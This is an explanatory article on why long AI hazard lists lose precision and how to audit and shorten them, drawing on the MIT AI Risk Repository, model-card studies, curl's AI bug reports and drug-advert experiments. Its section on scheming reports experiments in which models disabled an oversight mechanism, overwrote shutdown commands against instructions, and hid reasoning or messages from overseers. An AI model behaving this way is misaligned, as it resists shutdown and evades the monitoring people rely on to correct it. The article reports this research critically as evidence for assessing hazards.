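# The costs of overinclusive AI hazard lists, and how to shorten a list responsibly

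## What AI hazard lists are for and how long they have become

An AI hazard list is an inventory of ways artificial intelligence might cause harm. Companies use these lists to plan safety work before they release a system, regulators use them when drafting rules, and auditors use them to look for gaps. The entries range from biased hiring software to help with building weapons to the loss of human control over advanced systems. Researchers have published dozens of these lists, most since 2020, and one collection now holds 1,725 entries. Some of those entries repeat one another, some do not describe a hazard, and some are too vague to act on. Whether a long list is the cautious choice depends on how people use it, even though leaving something out seems more dangerous than including too much.

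### Hazards, risks and two measures of a list

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an advanced AI system is safe, gives the usual engineering definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A risk is a hazard combined with the likelihood and severity of the harm. A language model that can write working malware is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how many people would use the model that way, what defences they would meet and how much damage would follow. People writing about AI often treat the two words as interchangeable, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. Most published lists of "AI risks" are lists of hazards, with no estimate of likelihood or severity.

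Two measures borrowed from information retrieval describe how good a list is:

- Precision = sound entries on the list ÷ all entries on the list
- Recall = real hazards on the list ÷ all real hazards

Suppose a system has 100 real hazards, and its owners keep a list of 50 entries, 40 of which each name a different real hazard. The list's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. The owners then add 50 more entries, 10 of which each name a different real hazard that the list lacked. Recall rises to 50%, but precision falls to 50%. A new entry can never lower recall, so an editor who worries only about omissions has no reason to stop adding entries. Precision is easier to estimate than recall because people can check the entries one by one, whereas nobody has the full set of real hazards needed to measure recall. The nearest substitute is to compare one list with many others.

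### Catalogue, register, checklist

Hazard lists serve three purposes, and the right length differs for each.

A catalogue is for reference. Its maintainers want it to be complete, and its users search or filter it. An irrelevant entry barely inconveniences users, because most of them never see it.

A risk register is a working document that gives each risk a rating, an owner and a planned response. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the register as the way an organisation tracks risks and tells its decision-makers about them. Senior managers combine the registers from lower levels of the organisation into a shorter document, the risk profile, which US government guidance defines as "a prioritized inventory of the most significant risks" and contrasts with a complete inventory.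 In ordinary risk management, then, the people who allocate money and staff are already meant to receive a shortened list.

A checklist prompts someone to do or confirm something at a given moment, such as before publishing research. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed risk-assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They like checklists because one team can write the questions and the whole staff can then help judge risks. But they advise keeping them "as short and simple as possible", since employees who find a checklist burdensome may ignore it or fill it in superficially. This is professional advice, not a measured result. They also warn that checklists tend to miss hazards nobody anticipated, and that the open-ended questions that might catch those hazards require more expertise from the user.

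Length affects catalogues, registers and checklists differently. At one minute per entry, 1,725 entries take nearly 29 hours to read. The user of a catalogue never has to read them all, but the keeper of a register has to do so at every review and find an owner for each entry. Someone using a checklist for a release due that afternoon will stop reading. Problems therefore tend to start when a list made for one purpose is used for another. Koessler and Schuett recommend broad taxonomies of risk as raw material for checklists, which is sensible as long as someone selects which entries to include.

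### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The 1,725 entries belong to the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and several other organisations first released in August 2024. It started with 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. It had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026, when Slattery, Saeri and colleagues published the project's journal article, *The AI Risk Repository* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the increases in between, in rounded figures that add up to slightly more than 1,725.

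| Release | Frameworks added | Frameworks in total | Entries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 |

The number of frameworks grew by 72% and the number of entries by 122%. The first 43 frameworks supplied about 18 entries each, and the next 31 supplied about 31 each. So the number of entries grew both because there were more frameworks and because the newer ones had longer lists.

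The team included only documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks and covered more than one sector and more than one kind of risk. Its first search retrieved 17,288 records, of which the team read 91 in full and found that 43 qualified. It has accepted a smaller share of outside suggestions over time, taking 22 of 44 between May 2024 and March 2025, then 9 of 78 up to December 2025.

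Once a document qualifies, a team member copies its risk categories and subcategories into a spreadsheet with little further selection, keeping the original wording and recording each description and page number. One person extracts each document, and the team meets to settle doubtful cases. Slattery and colleagues concede that having two people extract each document independently would reduce error. This method lets researchers trace every entry to a quotation and a page, but it also produces a high count, because the total measures how much people have written about AI hazards rather than how many hazards there are. If twenty frameworks name the same hazard, it enters twenty times. A broad heading such as "Privacy risks" counts as an entry, and so does a narrower one such as the leaking of sensitive information.

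Two classification schemes make the collection searchable. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment, with an "other" option for unclear cases. AI systems are listed as the cause in 42% of entries and humans in 38%. The harm arises after deployment in 62% of entries and before it in 13%. The domain taxonomy sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and "Environmental harm". For each scheme, the researchers sorted entries into a published taxonomy, revised it where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the taxonomy stabilized. A user can combine the two schemes, for instance to separate models that someone deliberately trained on toxic material from models that produce it by accident.

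The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents the repository as an overview of threats, a common frame of reference and a resource for research, audits and policy. These are uses for a catalogue, and Slattery and colleagues say that the database does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. They suggest using the 24 subdomains, not the 1,725 entries, as a checklist for design reviews. The MIT AI Risk Initiative directs people to the repository to find out what risks exist, and to a separate page of expert ratings to find out which ones matter most.

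Publicity for the database has been less careful. In the launch announcement from CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, project co-author Neil Thompson called the database "a comprehensive checklist" and left ranking the risks to a later phase. An auditor who used it as a checklist would have had more than 700 items to check in 2024 and would have over 1,700 now.

### The case for breadth

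The argument for such a large catalogue is that any single framework covers only part of the field. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, worried at the launch that decision-makers would unknowingly consult incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots". The figures give his concern some support. In 2024, the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains then in use, and the best mentioned 70%. In the 2026 version, frameworks cover between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains. The median is 8, so a company that relies on one typical framework will see about a third of the field.

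Only 7% of the documents mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another, such as collusion between trading agents, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. Soroush Pour, a co-author whose company tests AI systems for safety, said in the same announcement that without a comprehensive database, evaluators do not know what to test for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that it is still unclear which hazardous events the developer of a frontier system should identify. A broad list is reasonable when nobody can say with confidence where the danger lies.

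The coverage figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a few of the low-scoring documents are narrow on purpose. One report in the collection scores 1 out of 24 because it covers only multi-agent risks.

A bigger problem with using these figures to defend long lists is that they count subdomains, and a framework gets full credit for a subdomain with a single entry. A list with one good entry for each of the 24 subdomains would score higher than every framework in the review. The figures are therefore strong evidence for covering many subdomains, but not for having many entries in each. Still, 24 entries would be too few for many readers. One subdomain combines malware, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens, which call for different experts and defences. The useful length is somewhere between 24 entries and the length of the long lists, depending on who has to act.

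### Surplus entries and premature ones

A surplus entry is one that does not earn its place on a particular list. There are four ways to fail.

An entry is spurious if no credible path leads from the hazard to the stated harm. For example, "system resists being switched off" is spurious in a register for a spam filter that only scores emails, because the filter cannot plan and has no means of resisting. The same entry may be sound in a catalogue that covers all AI systems.

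A duplicate repeats a hazard already on the list, usually in other words. For example, "chatbot reveals personal data from its training set" might appear in one row and "training-data leakage compromises privacy" forty rows later. An editor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and merge two different hazards because they share a name. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Merging those two would remove a real hazard from the list.

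Out-of-scope entries fall outside the list's subject. The MIT team found one that read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was itself a risk. During causal coding, the team set aside this entry and 86 others because they did not meet its definition of risk. The total of 1,725 entries still includes all 87, or 5%.

Finally, an entry is not actionable if nobody would do anything differently because of it. The team also found "damage to political and economic institutions", which it judged too broad to classify. The worry may be serious, but a product manager who reads that phrase the week before a release cannot tell from it what to test, which feature to change or whom to call.

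Spurious entries need the most care because they can look exactly like premature hazards, which are not credible for today's systems but may become so. In 2018 an editor could reasonably have struck out "AI systems pass each other hidden messages", given what chatbots could do then. Slattery and colleagues now cite research in which advanced language models did this and equally capable overseer models failed to notice. An editor can tell the two kinds of entry apart by asking what would have to change for the harm to occur. Someone would have to replace the spam filter with a different kind of system, whereas the hidden messages only required models to keep improving, as people expected.

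The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Some AI risks have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The editor of a hazard list faces a smaller version of this dilemma with every doubtful entry. Deleting the entry risks overlooking a hazard that later becomes likely, while keeping it on the working list takes up attention for a hazard that may never occur.

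Each new entry may help a reader prevent a harm they would otherwise have missed, but it also takes a little time and care away from the existing entries. These small losses accumulate because organisations add entries more readily than they remove them. In a catalogue, the loss is close to zero, so adding an entry is nearly always worthwhile. In a register or a checklist, a new entry makes people less safe if it prevents less harm than it lets through by making readers busier and leading them to trust the list less.

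## How to tell whether a list has too many entries

To tell whether a hazard list has too many entries, its owners need to know its precision, the share of its entries that are sound. Length alone does not show this, since a register of 240 entries may suit a hospital group that runs fifty AI systems, while one of 40 may be mostly repetition. The owners can estimate precision from a random sample without reading the whole list. At five minutes per entry, a sample of 60 takes each reader five hours.

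### Auditing a sample

1. Write down what the list is for, which systems it covers and who has to act on it. Without this, nobody can say which entries are out of scope or not actionable.
2. Number the entries and draw the sample with a random-number generator. Choosing the entries that look doubtful, or the first 60, gives a figure for those entries only.
3. Give the sample and the full list to two people who know the systems. Working alone, each of them labels every sampled entry as sound, duplicate, out of scope, spurious or not actionable.
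4. Compare the two sets of labels, record how often they match, and settle the differences by discussion or with a third person.
5. Divide the number of sound entries by the size of the sample, and report the result with a 95% interval.

Many entries fail in more than one way, so before they start, the two readers should agree on an order in which to check for faults, and record the first they find. They also need to agree which copy of a repeated hazard counts as the original. The simplest choice is the earliest row in the full list. If four rows name the same hazard, the first can then count as sound and the other three as duplicates, whichever of them the sample includes. Without this rule, a reader may mark all four as duplicates, and the estimate will leave out a real hazard. The readers need the full list to apply the rule, because in a sample of one entry in four, a sampled entry's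 duplicate will usually be outside the sample.

Suppose a company audits a register of 240 entries this way (the register is invented) and gets these results:

| Label | Entries in the sample of 60 | Share | Estimate for all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 21 | 35% | 84 |
| Out of scope | 9 | 15% | 36 |
| Not actionable | 9 | 15% | 36 |
| Spurious | 6 | 10% | 24 |
| Sound | 15 | 25% | 60 |

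The estimated precision is 25%. Another sample of 60 would have given a somewhat different figure, and the interval shows by how much. Wilson's formula works well for samples of this size:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of sound entries (0.25), n is the sample size (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result runs from about 16% to 37%, or roughly 38 to 89 sound entries in the whole register. The true interval is a little narrower, because the company sampled a quarter of the register and the formula assumes a much larger register. The company can be confident that well over half the entries are surplus. If it doubled the sample to 120 and found the same share, the interval would shrink to 18% to 33%, but the company would have read twice as many entries to reach the same conclusion.

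The interval accounts only for chance in which entries were sampled. A bigger sample won't correct for readers who misjudge entries, so the level of agreement between them matters too. Suppose they gave the same label to 48 of the 60 entries, or 80%. If both readers used the five labels in the proportions shown in the table, they would agree on 24% of entries by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.80 − 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.24) = 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A low kappa usually means that the definitions are too loose. It also helps to check which labels the readers confused. Precision stays the same if one wrote "duplicate" where the other wrote "not actionable", but if they disagreed over "sound" and "spurious", it depends on who was right, and they should ask someone who knows the technology.

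Published audits of real registers are scarce. The closest is a master's thesis by Westergård (2025), *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant*, about the register of Inclus, a company that specialises in risk management. The register listed 58 risks, nine of them with no description. On the advice of an AI assistant, Westergård merged 30 entries into 9 and removed 8 others, which cut the list by half, to 29. Merging alone removed 21 entries, or 36% of the register. Westergård also added six risks, so a register can be both too long and incomplete. The 50% reduction is a rough figure, because Westergård had built the assistant with the company and the thesis reports no independent second sorting. Still, if a risk management company had a register in this state, other companies probably have similar ones.

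### Copies and blank forms

Duplicates were the biggest problem at Inclus, and they are a bigger one in public documentation of AI models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a short document that describes what a model does and where it may fail. The team searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had one, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates.

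Most of the repetition came from blank templates. In 52,983 cards, or 83% of those with a risk section, the developer hadn't filled in the information the template requested. Others just pointed to another model's card. The 9,668 cards with real content mentioned risks 37,401 times. Removing copies left 3,588 distinct mentions, and a final check by hand reduced these to 2,863 unique risks, about one for every 13 original mentions.

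Rao and colleagues used software to compare both the wording and the meaning of the entries, setting its thresholds on a sample of their own data. A final manual review then cut the list by another 20%. Software is good for finding likely duplicates, but an auditor who relies on it alone will overestimate precision.

Not all of the 2,863 unique risks are sound. "Makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", for example, apply to every model. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". That could lead to fraud, political disinformation or nothing harmful, and Rao and colleagues judge the description too vague to help anyone prevent harm. They recommend that each entry at least state the situation in which the harm might occur. Under that rule, the developer's warning might become "a scammer uses the model to impersonate a relative on a video call", which a safety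 team can work on.

### One hazard listed as a cause, a mechanism and a harm

Some duplicates share no words because they describe the same hazard at different points between cause and harm. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) argues that most published lists mix these points together. Its example is a list that includes "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Discriminatory outcomes are a harm, dataset bias is a way that harm comes about, and lack of team diversity is a possible root cause. All three might belong to one hazard, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. An auditor has to know which outcome to measure, where to look for it and what to recommend, and a flat list doesn't separate these.

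Their solution is to make each harm an entry and list under it the ways it can arise. They split an entry if checking it would take two different methods, and merge two entries if auditors would always test them together. This rule currently gives them 70 entries, of which a full audit of one system typically uses between 10 and 30. Readers who disagree over duplicates could use the same rule, since it is easier to decide whether two risks would be tested together than whether they are the same.

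Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain more broadly that people name AI risks without working out how to measure them. Of at least 74 existing taxonomies, they write, "almost all stop at the catalog". To show how a risk can be measured, they grade one, the leaking of personal data, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. Researchers had put email addresses into the model's input and counted how often it disclosed them. The model leaked the address in 0% of trials with no prior example of a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. On the Eticas scale, those rates have severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The worst one sets the grade, an E, whereas an average of 45% would have hidden how easily the model stopped refusing.

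Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial reason to regard an untested list as unfinished. It publishes its full method for this worked example but keeps most of the rest private, and it has run the whole process only on selected privacy and bias risks. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the method works elsewhere. The point about causes and harms is correct, though, and they can check it by reading almost any list.

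An emphasis on testing can go too far. If a register's owners deleted every entry without a test, they would lose the slow and unfamiliar hazards first, such as doctors gradually losing diagnostic skills because they rely on AI. Eticas keeps leaks from one customer to another in its entry on personal data, although it has no test for them yet, and leaves the gap visible. In a sample audit, an entry like that can still count as sound if someone would act on it, for example by developing the missing test.

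### Hazards without incidents

"Spurious" is the hardest label to assign, because the reader has to decide that no credible path leads to the harm. One shortcut is to strike out every entry that has no known incidents. Rao and colleagues provide figures that show what this would do to a list. They compared the risks that developers mention in model cards with the entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which come mainly from researchers, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. The table gives the share of each source that falls under five kinds of harm.

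| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers mostly wrote about bias and toxic output (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%), which make up 27% and 24% of incidents.

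Rao and colleagues think it would be a mistake to shorten a list based on incidents alone. An editor who did so would cut the most from the socioeconomic and environmental entries, where researchers' share is more than four times the share of incidents. They call the researchers' focus "forward-looking", because harms to a whole society take longer to appear and are harder for reporters to trace. A slow decline in the quality of office jobs, for example, could be well under way without producing a single entry in the database, because it lacks the specific victim, date and sum of money that a deepfake scam has.

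Rare disasters may also be missing from incident records because they haven't happened yet. A hazard with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year has about a 90% chance of causing none in ten years. Other hazards have no incidents because people have guarded against them. An empty record is evidence against a hazard only if the harm would probably have happened by now and someone would probably have reported it. But if thousands of companies have used the same kind of spam filter for years without a certain failure, that failure is probably not worth listing.

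The percentages also measure different things. A list needs only one good entry for a harm that happens every day, but it might need several for a harm that could happen in several ways. So the gap between the researchers' 18% and the incidents' 4% does not mean that anyone has the wrong priorities. Incident records are more useful for finding omissions from a list. For example, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of recorded incidents, and a register for a system that generates voices or faces should mention them.

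### Claims about scheming and the lesson of the apes

Experiments can provide evidence before any incident occurs, though an entry may go beyond what the experiments showed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines a prominent case, "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not want. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They compare the research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

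The ape research began with exciting results. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But the researchers had often raised the animals themselves and hoped for a historic discovery. They wrote down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then filmed every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published, funding for the field collapsed.

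Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and language that attributes human motives to software. They conclude that the research they reviewed is not rigorous enough to support strong claims "either way". They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

An editor can use the same criticisms to check the evidence behind any entry, looking first for a count. A single alarming transcript shows that something can happen, but the editor also needs to know how many times the researchers tried and what the system did under ordinary conditions.

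The instructions that researchers gave the system also matter. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers ordered a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Sometimes it disabled an oversight mechanism. This is evidence that the model is capable of such behaviour, but weaker evidence of propensity, the tendency to do it without being pushed. In another experiment, researchers gave models a set of maths problems and asked them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions forbade it. That is better evidence of propensity, because the behaviour went against the instructions.

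Finally, the behavior behind an entry may have a more ordinary explanation. When researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions, the models often switched to the suggested answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. Some people interpret this as concealment, but the written reasoning could also just be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

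A register entry such as "the model schemes against its operators" names a credible hazard, so it isn't spurious, but it claims too much and doesn't specify what to test. Summerfield and colleagues accept that there are credible paths to scheming: developers may train a system on badly specified goals, the training text is full of human deception, and AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. "An agent disables a monitoring step that blocks its task" is closer to what the experiments found, and an engineer can check for it. The experiments in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have released much more capable models since, so anyone who cites the review today, on either side, should also look at newer results.

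### Why a wide search finds mostly false positives

A careful team can still produce a mostly spurious list if it searches widely enough. Suppose a team collects 1,000 candidate hazards from workshops, papers and a language model, and 20 of them are real. Its reviewers recognise 90% of the real hazards and wrongly accept only 10% of the others. They will flag 18 of the 20 real hazards, along with 98 of the 980 that are not real. The list then has 116 entries and a precision of 16%, even though the reviewers were right nine times out of ten. The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of real hazards among the candidates. At a base rate of 2%, the other candidates outnumber the real ones by 49 to 1, so accepting even 10% of them adds far more entries than the real hazards do.

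The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Real hazards flagged | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Reviewers catch every real hazard | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Reviewers wrongly accept 5%, not 10% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| The team adds 1,000 candidates, 2 of them real | 20 | 198 | 9% |
| A second team reviews the 116 flagged entries | 16 | 10 | 62% |

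Making the reviewers more alert hardly helps. Doubling the number of candidates adds about two more real hazards and a hundred more false ones. Adding a second review improves precision by far the most, but it also removes about two more real hazards. It works this well only if the second team makes different mistakes from the first. Reviewers with the same training and blind spots will tend to approve the same bad entries.

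### Entries and reports written by language models

Language models have made it very easy to produce candidates, so the base rate matters more. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested one on a formal hazard analysis using a method called STPA. Engineers using STPA take each command in a system and ask how it could be unsafe, for instance because it comes too late or not at all. Even a small system with 20 commands can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which are accounts of how those actions or other faults could lead to harm.

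Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the 50 actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. That is a precision of 78% (Wilson interval 65% to 87%). The researchers cite two earlier studies of older models in which about half of the output or less was correct.

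The raters approved of the loss scenarios even more, accepting 49 out of 50 (98%). But 22 of the 49 concerned hazards that the prompt had included as examples from other systems. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. If the raters had written down the scope rule beforehand and applied it strictly, they would have accepted 27 out of 50 (54%).

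Results in Westergård's study were more modest. Of ten new risks that the AI assistant proposed, three were added to the register unchanged, four were merged with other entries and three were discarded. In one description, the assistant also cited a European report for a claim about customer relationships, which the report does not discuss. When Westergård asked which risks to remove, the assistant named 18, including ten it had suggested earlier.

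The best long-run record comes from software security. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has more than twenty billion installations. Its maintainers have published what happened as outsiders began using AI to look for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so a report of one resembles a hazard entry, but it is easier to verify because the maintainers can usually check it by running the code.

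Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of that year's vulnerability reports had turned out to be genuine, and that about 20% were "AI slop", plausible text about problems that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. At those rates, failed reports took the team a combined 29 to 228 hours for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

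Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%, about its 2024 level, even though nearly every reporter was now using AI. Maintainers of many other projects told him the same. The burden was now the number of reports. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's May figure of more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

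| Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| January to early July 2025 | about 5% |
| March and April 2026 | 15% to 16% |
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 1 of 5 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) |

The two scans show how much precision depends on what a list is supposed to contain. The Mythos report described all five of its findings as "confirmed". Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team agreed with one. Three others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. In November Anthropic emailed the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a newer service, OSS Scanner. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found no bug in three. The suggested fix for the remaining one would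 have introduced the vulnerability that the claim described. The email's precision was 11% as a list of vulnerabilities and 91% as a list of things wrong with curl. The team had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the first figure but doesn't affect the second.

The scanner was still useful despite its low precision. In September an Anthropic researcher had used it to find a flaw that could, in unlikely circumstances, let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it. By Stenberg's count, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, the same number that the project's reward programme had turned up between 2019 and July 2025.

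If a hazard register accepts machine-written entries, its owners should sample those entries separately, record how serious the valid ones are, and repeat the audit when the model changes. The July 2025 figures from curl on AI-assisted reports were no longer a reliable guide to such reports nine months later.

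## What weak entries do to a reader's judgment and attention

An audit can show that three-quarters of a register is surplus without showing whether the surplus does any harm. A careful reader might skip the weak entries and treat the good ones as before. People who want shorter lists argue that weak entries make serious hazards seem milder, make real hazards easier to miss, teach readers to ignore warnings, and use up concern that other hazards deserve. Researchers have tested each of these ideas, mostly on members of the public and mostly outside AI. They have found good evidence that weak items lower judged severity and that people miss rare targets. Studies of false warnings have produced conflicting results, and worry about one danger doesn't usually seem to reduce worry about another.

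### Minor items can make serious ones seem milder

In the United States, adverts for prescription drugs have to mention frequent side effects as well as serious ones, so a warning about strokes may come right before one about dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested whether listing the minor side effects makes a drug seem safer. They ran six online experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, 804 people listened to a real advert for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full advert rated the side effects as less severe, even though it listed three more.

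The same thing happened with other drugs and formats. The table gives average severity ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Drug and format | People | All side effects | Major ones only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advert | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.19 |
| Lunesta, print advert | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.32 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.41 |
| Concerta, advert text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.34 |
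| Xylopinol (an invented drug), short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

The pooled difference across the experiments was small, at 0.285 standard deviations (95% interval 0.20 to 0.37). If the ratings follow a normal curve, there is about a 58% chance that someone who saw only the major side effects would give a higher rating than someone who saw all the side effects. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

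Sivanathan and Kakkar attribute the result to averaging. Suppose a system has two hazards, with severities of 9 and 8 out of 10. A reader who adds them gets 17, and a reader who averages them gets 8.5. If three hazards with a severity of 2 are added to the list, the sum rises to 23, but the average falls to 4.6. The average describes how bad a typical entry is, which people rarely need to know before a release. Adding is closer to the right way to judge how much could go wrong, because a system with all five hazards is not safer than one with only the worst two.

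Real readers seem to do something in between. The four serious side effects of Xylopinol scored 5.85 on their own. If people would rate a headache or a dry mouth at 2, a plain average of all six side effects would be about 4.6, but the actual rating was 5.52. To produce that rating, each minor side effect would need about a fifth of the weight of a serious one. With the same weights, the three extra hazards in the example above would lower the average from 8.5 to 7.1, and thirty such hazards would lower it to 3.7. A hazard register may contain dozens of weak entries, but the experiments added only a few minor side effects at a time, so the last figure is an extrapolation.

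When the researchers asked the Cymbalta listeners to recall the major side effects, those who had heard the full advert remembered more than those who had heard the shorter version, 3.18 on average against 2.78, so inattention to a long list doesn't explain the result. People who recalled more major side effects rated the drug as more dangerous if they had heard the shorter version, but recall made no difference to the ratings of those who had heard the full one.

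Emphasis removed the effect in the Xylopinol experiment. A third group of 204 people saw all six side effects, with the four serious ones in large, bold, red type and the other two in ordinary black. They gave an average rating of 5.84, almost exactly the same as people who saw only the serious ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar take this as further evidence of averaging, because readers could see from the emphasis which items deserved more weight. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because red type may be alarming in itself and no group saw the serious side effects alone in red. Whatever the explanation, the result suggests that marking the serious entries can have some of the benefit of deleting the others.

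Sorting a register by severity may not help much if every row still looks the same. In a separate test with 200 people, the ratings were about the same whether the minor side effects came before the serious ones or after them (5.62 and 5.72), though a test of that size could easily miss a small difference.

The evidence about what people do is weaker than the evidence about how they judge. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, longer lists of side effects had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drugs, although the study concludes that longer lists make drugs more attractive. The researchers did find an indirect effect, in which longer lists went with lower severity ratings, and lower severity ratings went with greater attractiveness. The same two researchers also ran all six experiments and recruited all their participants through Amazon Mechanical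 Turk. The broader idea has independent support, because psychologists since the 1980s have found that irrelevant details weaken people's judgments of, for example, a suspect's guilt or a student's ability. The study's new claim, that relevant but minor harms have a similar effect, would be much more secure with an independent replication.

Trained reviewers have some protection, since they usually rate each entry separately before forming an overall impression. That protection is lost when someone has to turn the whole register into one decision, like a board member who reads 240 rows and then votes on a release. Some of the averaging may be deliberate, because if a company reports the average score of its open risks, a product team can improve its figure by adding trivial ones. Grading by the worst result, as the Eticas auditors do for leaks of personal data, avoids this.

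### Real hazards are easier to miss when they are rare

For a reader, precision is how often the next entry turns out to be sound. Psychologists call the equivalent figure in search experiments prevalence, and they have found that people miss more targets when prevalence is low. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool such as a hammer or a saw among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets people missed.

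| Images containing a target | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | – | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | – | 31% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | – | – |

The correction key helped a lot because people had often noticed the tool just after giving the wrong answer. They had got used to answering "no" and were responding in under three seconds. A person who spends five minutes on each entry in a register is unlikely to make that kind of slip, so the 31% figure does not apply directly to register reviews.

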